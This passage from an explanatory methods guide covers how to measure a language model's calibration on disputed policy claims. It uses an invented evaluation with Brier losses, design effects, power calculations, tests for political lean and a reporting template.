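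Fedorova and colleagues found that corrections transferred better when they were based on how the model had reasoned, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or seriously considered several answers. These corrections improved on the model's original confidence in 11 of the 12 transfers. For policy claims, a scorer could similarly check whether a model's errors depend on how it reaches its credences, since a correction based on that may transfer better than one based on the subject.

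Other recent tests also have mixed results. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found that corrections fitted on one dataset improved calibration on another, provided the model erred in the same direction on both. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a separate model to judge confidence in mathematical answers, and its judgments transferred well to factual questions. But in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), corrections fitted on easier mathematics problems helped on harder ones, while corrections fitted on harder problems generally made calibration worse on easier ones. A record on hard questions may therefore not be a reliable guide to easier ones.

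*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for signs of confidence in models' internal activity. The signs transferred between similar datasets but not reliably between factual recall, logic and mathematics. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested a confidence threshold below which a model declines to answer. A Llama model answered 28.8% of the questions on one multiple-choice test when the threshold was fitted on another, and 69.5% when it was fitted on the same test. The Qwen and Gemma models answered none when the threshold was fitted on the other test.

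These researchers tested confidence in answers to factual, logical and mathematical questions, which differs from a credence in a claim about a policy. Their results are a good reason to test whether calibration transfers, but weak evidence about whether it would transfer to claims about minimum wages. A scorer could start with trials and then test transfer on questions closer and closer to the disputed ones, first natural experiments and then claims that took many years to resolve. If calibration gets worse at each step, she has little reason to trust it on claims that remain unresolved. If it holds, she has more reason to trust it, but she still has to assume that the unresolved claims don't differ in some further way.

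### Which faults each method would find

The table applies the three methods to four possible faults in a model, assuming the scorer has enough audits and resolved questions to measure the average loss accurately.

| Fault | Coherence checks | Random audits | Record on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related credences contradict each other | Yes | Only as part of a higher loss | Only as part of a higher loss |
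| Overconfident on all policy claims | Not if the credences are coherent | Yes | Yes |
| Overconfident only on unresolved claims that a study could answer | Not if the credences are coherent | Yes | No |
| Overconfident only on claims that no study could answer | Not if the credences are coherent | No | No |

Training could produce the last fault, because developers can reward accuracy only where they have answers. A model might learn to give careful credences about state minimum wage rises, which economists will study, but not about a federal rise that Congress rejected.

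## Assembling the full check and reading its result

Each method in the earlier sections suits only some questions and misses faults that another would find, so a full check has to combine them. The evaluation below and all its results are invented. It collects one language model's credences in 60 claims about policy effects.

| Group | Questions | Example | What supplies the answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
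| New trials | 30 | A wage subsidy raises employment by at least 2 points | The trial's planned estimate | Brier loss |
| Delayed references | 18 | State minimum wage rises reduce low-wage employment | A vote by a panel of economists in October 2031 | Brier loss, corrected for the panel's error rates (section 9) |
| No expected answer | 12 | A $15 federal minimum wage in 2021 would have cost at least a million jobs | Nothing | Squared distance from the average of a panel of forecasters |

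### What the scorer records in advance

On 1 March 2027, before any of the trials report, the scorer saves:

- the wording of each question, with its threshold, reference, reading date, fallback and void rule;
- the group each question belongs to and, for the first group, the trial it comes from;
- the error rates she will assume for the economists (20% false yes, 10% false no);
- the political side that a "yes" would please;
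- the simple forecasts she will compare the model with, and the tests she will run;
- the model's version, settings, prompt and answers.

A model may answer the same question differently each time. When Vivalt sent identical requests twice, GPT-5.1's two sets of forecasts correlated at 0.90, and the other models' at 0.96 to 0.99. The scorer therefore asks each question five times, calculates the loss for each answer, and averages the five losses. Averaging the credences first would make the model look better than it is, because an average usually scores better than the single answer a user gets.

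The five answers still count as one question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of testing language models, warns that treating repeated answers as separate questions gives the wrong standard error.

### Three groups, three results

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the model gives the same credence each time it is asked about a claim, and that the trials are large enough to leave little doubt about the answers. The model gives 80% to 24 of the trial claims, of which 17 prove true, and 40% to the other six, of which two prove true. Its average Brier loss is 0.217. A calibrated model with the same credences would have an expected loss of 0.176, and a model that always gives 50% would have a loss of 0.25.

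The model's lead over a constant 50% forecast is 0.033. The standard error of that lead, calculated from the per-question differences in loss, is 0.046 even if the questions are independent. The trials therefore don't show that the model is better than a constant 50%.

The model gives each of the 18 claims in the second group a 70% probability. By October 2031 the economists have voted yes on ten and no on six. They never vote on the other two, which are void. The corrected loss averages 0.247, with a standard error of about 0.07.

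For the 12 claims without an answer, the average squared distance from the forecasters' panel is 0.03, or a typical gap of about 17 percentage points. This measures agreement with the panel, not accuracy. The scorer can add coherence checks to all three groups but can't use random audits on the third (section 12).

### What 17 out of 24 can show

Of the 24 claims the model gave 80%, 71% were true, nine points too few. If the model were calibrated and the claims independent, the share of true claims would have a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 24), or about 8 points, and would be 71% or lower 19% of the time.

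Mistakes in the answer key could also explain the shortfall. If two of the seven claims marked false were really true, the share would be 19 out of 24, or 79%. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a correct, confident answer marked wrong looks exactly like overconfidence. Correcting the key in that study raised measured accuracy by three points for one model and four for another.

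The claims aren't independent, either. The 24 claims in the invented evaluation come from six trials, four from each. If a job-training programme fails because its teachers don't turn up, all four claims about it may be false.

Suppose each result has variance v, and any two results from the same trial have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of four results is then

4v + 12ρv = 4v(1 + 3ρ)

because four results form 12 ordered pairs. Independent results would have a variance of only 4v. The ratio between the two variances is the *design effect*. For groups of m questions it is

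1 + (m − 1)ρ

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, credits this formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. It is also the denominator of the formula in section 4 for the Mariel papers. With four questions per trial and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1.9. The standard error grows by a factor of √1.9, from about 8 points to about 11, and the 24 claims provide about as much information as 13 independent ones.

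Six trials also give a poor estimate of how much trials differ. *GYROval* (2026) cites a standard minimum of about 50 groups for the usual grouped standard errors, which tend to be too small with fewer. Anglin's method widens the interval to allow for this. If the claims were independent, the 95% interval for the share of true claims among those the model gave 80% would run from 51% to 85%. Adjusted for grouping and the small number of trials, it runs from 36% to 91%.

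A design effect of 1.9 is modest. Miller found that accounting for groups tripled the standard error on one reading test with several questions per passage, which implies a design effect of about nine. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) repeated each of 36 programming tasks 13 times and had design effects from 2.4 to 12.4.

### How many questions a useful test needs

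Suppose the scorer wants to detect a true gap of 10 points between the model's 80% credence and the frequency of true claims. She wants 80% *power*, meaning that the test would find the gap four times out of five. At the 5% significance level, the gap must then be about 2.8 times the standard error. A measured gap is significant at 1.96 standard errors, and the other 0.84 limits the chance of missing the true gap to one in five.

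The standard error must therefore be no more than 10/2.8, or 3.6 points. With n independent claims it is 40/√n points, so she needs roughly 125 claims. With the design effect of 1.9 she needs about 240. These are approximations. A fuller calculation for independent claims gives about 137 if the true frequency is 70%, and about 107 if it is 90%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, automates this kind of calculation.

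At four claims per trial, 240 claims require 60 trials. Writing more questions about the same six trials would help little, because at a correlation of 0.3 they can never provide more information than 6/0.3, or 20, independent questions.

She can also reverse the calculation and report the smallest gap her evaluation could reliably detect, as the programming study did. For the 24 grouped claims, that gap is about 32 points. The evaluation would usually detect a model whose 80% claims are true only half the time, but it can't distinguish a well-calibrated model from a moderately overconfident one.

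### Testing for political lean

A model may be more accurate when the evidence favours one political side than when it favours the other. To test this, the scorer should have people from both sides label each question by the side a "yes" would please, before they see any credences. "The minimum wage rise cut jobs by at least 2%" would be labelled "right" because a "yes" would please opponents of minimum wages. "Medicaid reduced deaths" would be labelled "left" because a "yes" would please supporters of public insurance. Questions on which the labellers disagree go into a neutral group.

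The *signed error* is the credence minus the outcome. A credence of 80% has a signed error of −0.2 if the claim is true and +0.8 if it is false. Over many questions, a calibrated model's signed errors average zero. A model that leans left will have a higher average on questions where "yes" pleases the left than on questions where it pleases the right.

Comparing the two groups separates political lean from a general tendency to say yes, like the one section 11 described in three older models. If a model overestimates every claim by 10 points, both averages are +10 and their difference is zero.

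| A "yes" would please | Trial questions | Average credence | Share true | Average signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The left | 12 | 73% | 58% | +15 points |
| The right | 12 | 73% | 67% | +7 points |
| Neither | 6 | 67% | 67% | 0 |

The difference between left and right is eight points, but its standard error is about 17 points even if the questions are independent. Detecting a true difference of 10 points with 80% power would take about 250 independent questions on each side, because both averages are uncertain.

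Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, ran a much larger test of political lean. For each of 10,490 published findings, they had four language models state which effect someone with a pro-government view and someone with a pro-market view would expect. The two expectations differed for 1,056 findings, and the published result matched one of them in 878 of these. They then asked 20 models to predict the results. On average the models were right 70.3% of the time when the result matched the pro-government expectation and 59.8% when it matched the pro-market one. The gap shrank only from 10.5 points to 9.5 when the researchers compared questions of similar rated difficulty.

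That gap is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because Lee and colleagues sorted the questions by their answers. In their data, 57.7% of the 878 results matched the pro-government side. A model that guessed that side at random 57.7% of the time would be right on 57.7% of the pro-government results and 42.3% of the pro-market ones, a gap of about 15 points, without overestimating how often either side is right.

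The signed-error test avoids this problem because the labels don't depend on the answers. Lee and colleagues report that 59.5% of the models' predictions that matched one of the two sides were pro-government, compared with 57.7% of results, which suggests an average lean of only about two points. Individual models differed more. Qwen 3-8B's mistakes leaned clearly towards the pro-government side, while Claude Opus 4.6's leaned towards the pro-market side.

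### When the reference has its own lean

The 57.7% may reflect how the economy works, in which case a good model should match it. It may also reflect which questions economists study and which results journals publish, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. The signed-error test can't separate these explanations, because it measures a model's lean relative to the reference.

Suppose half of the claims on each side are true, but the reference marks 60% of left-pleasing claims and 40% of right-pleasing claims as true. A model with no lean gives both groups an average credence of 50%. Its signed errors then average −10 points on the left-pleasing claims and +10 on the right-pleasing ones, so it appears to lean right. A model that shares the reference's lean averages 60% and 40%, so it appears neutral.

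The scorer can't assume that researchers' politics cause such a lean, since Auspurg and Brüderl dispute Borjas and Breznau's evidence for this. She can run the test on trials with registered plans, where researchers have less freedom to choose a result. For the delayed questions, she can score the model against a reference from each camp. If the apparent lean reverses from one reference to the other, she can't tell from the test which way the model leans.

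### Published evaluations to compare with

Vivalt's test is the closest in subject, although few of its questions concern disputed policies. Its 80% intervals contained about 75% of the results, but with at most 36 papers per model, that gap is too small to show that the intervals were miscalibrated. Even an evaluation of that size can miss calibration errors of several percentage points.

*ClimateX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023) tested whether three models could predict how confident scientists on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change were in statements from the panel's reports. The scientists had rated their confidence in each statement as low, medium, high or very high. GPT-4 predicted the right rating at most 47% of the time on 300 statements. All three models overstated the scientists' confidence in statements rated low or medium. The result for medium is better evidence,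 because low was the bottom of the scale and any mistake on those statements had to be an overstatement. The test measures how well a model predicts experts' ratings, which is different from predicting what is true (section 8).

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) includes a test of whether models state contested claims without any hedging more than 33% of the time. Hedging reveals little about calibration, since a model could write "some studies suggest job losses" whether its credence is 30% or 70%. None of these evaluations compares a model's stated probabilities on disputed policy claims with later results, so the invented evaluation has no direct benchmark.

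### Four misreadings

Averaging the two losses and the panel distance over the 58 questions that weren't void gives a single score of 0.19 for the whole evaluation, which is lower than the model's loss on either group with answers. The average is low only because the squared distances are small, and adding more unanswerable questions would lower it further.

Leaving out the unresolved questions is also misleading, because a reader who saw only the 46 scored questions would not know that the model's credences on another 14 remain untested. Paleka and colleagues warn that keeping only questions that resolve in time can skew a test, as in section 12's example of 200 claims.

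Ranking models by calibration alone can reward a model that assigns 50% to every claim. In the trial group, 19 of the 30 claims (63%) were true. That is 13 points from 50%, with a standard error of 9, so the constant forecast passes the calibration test too, even though it doesn't separate true claims from false ones. A smaller sample would make the test even easier to pass.

The most serious mistake is choosing the reference after seeing its answer. Suppose two references disagree on six of the 16 resolved claims in the delayed group. The model gave all six 70%, so a scorer who always picks the yes answer gets an average uncorrected loss 0.15 lower than one who always picks the no answer.

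### A reporting template

| What to report | The invented evaluation |
|---|---|
| Model and date | Version, prompt and settings saved on 1 March 2027; five answers per question |
| Questions | 60 asked, 46 scored, 2 void, 12 with no expected answer |
| Grouping | 30 trial questions from eight trials; assumed correlation 0.3 |
| Loss on trials | 0.217, against 0.25 for always saying 50%; standard error of the difference at least 0.046 |
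| Claims given 80% | 17 of 24 true (71%); 95% interval 36% to 91% |
| Smallest detectable gap | About 32 points |
| Loss on delayed references | 0.247, standard error 0.07; panel vote of October 2031; assumed error rates 20% and 10% |
| Questions with no answer | Average squared distance from the panel 0.03; accuracy unknown |
| Political lean | Left minus right +8 points, standard error at least 17; measured against trial results |
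| Departures from the plan | None |
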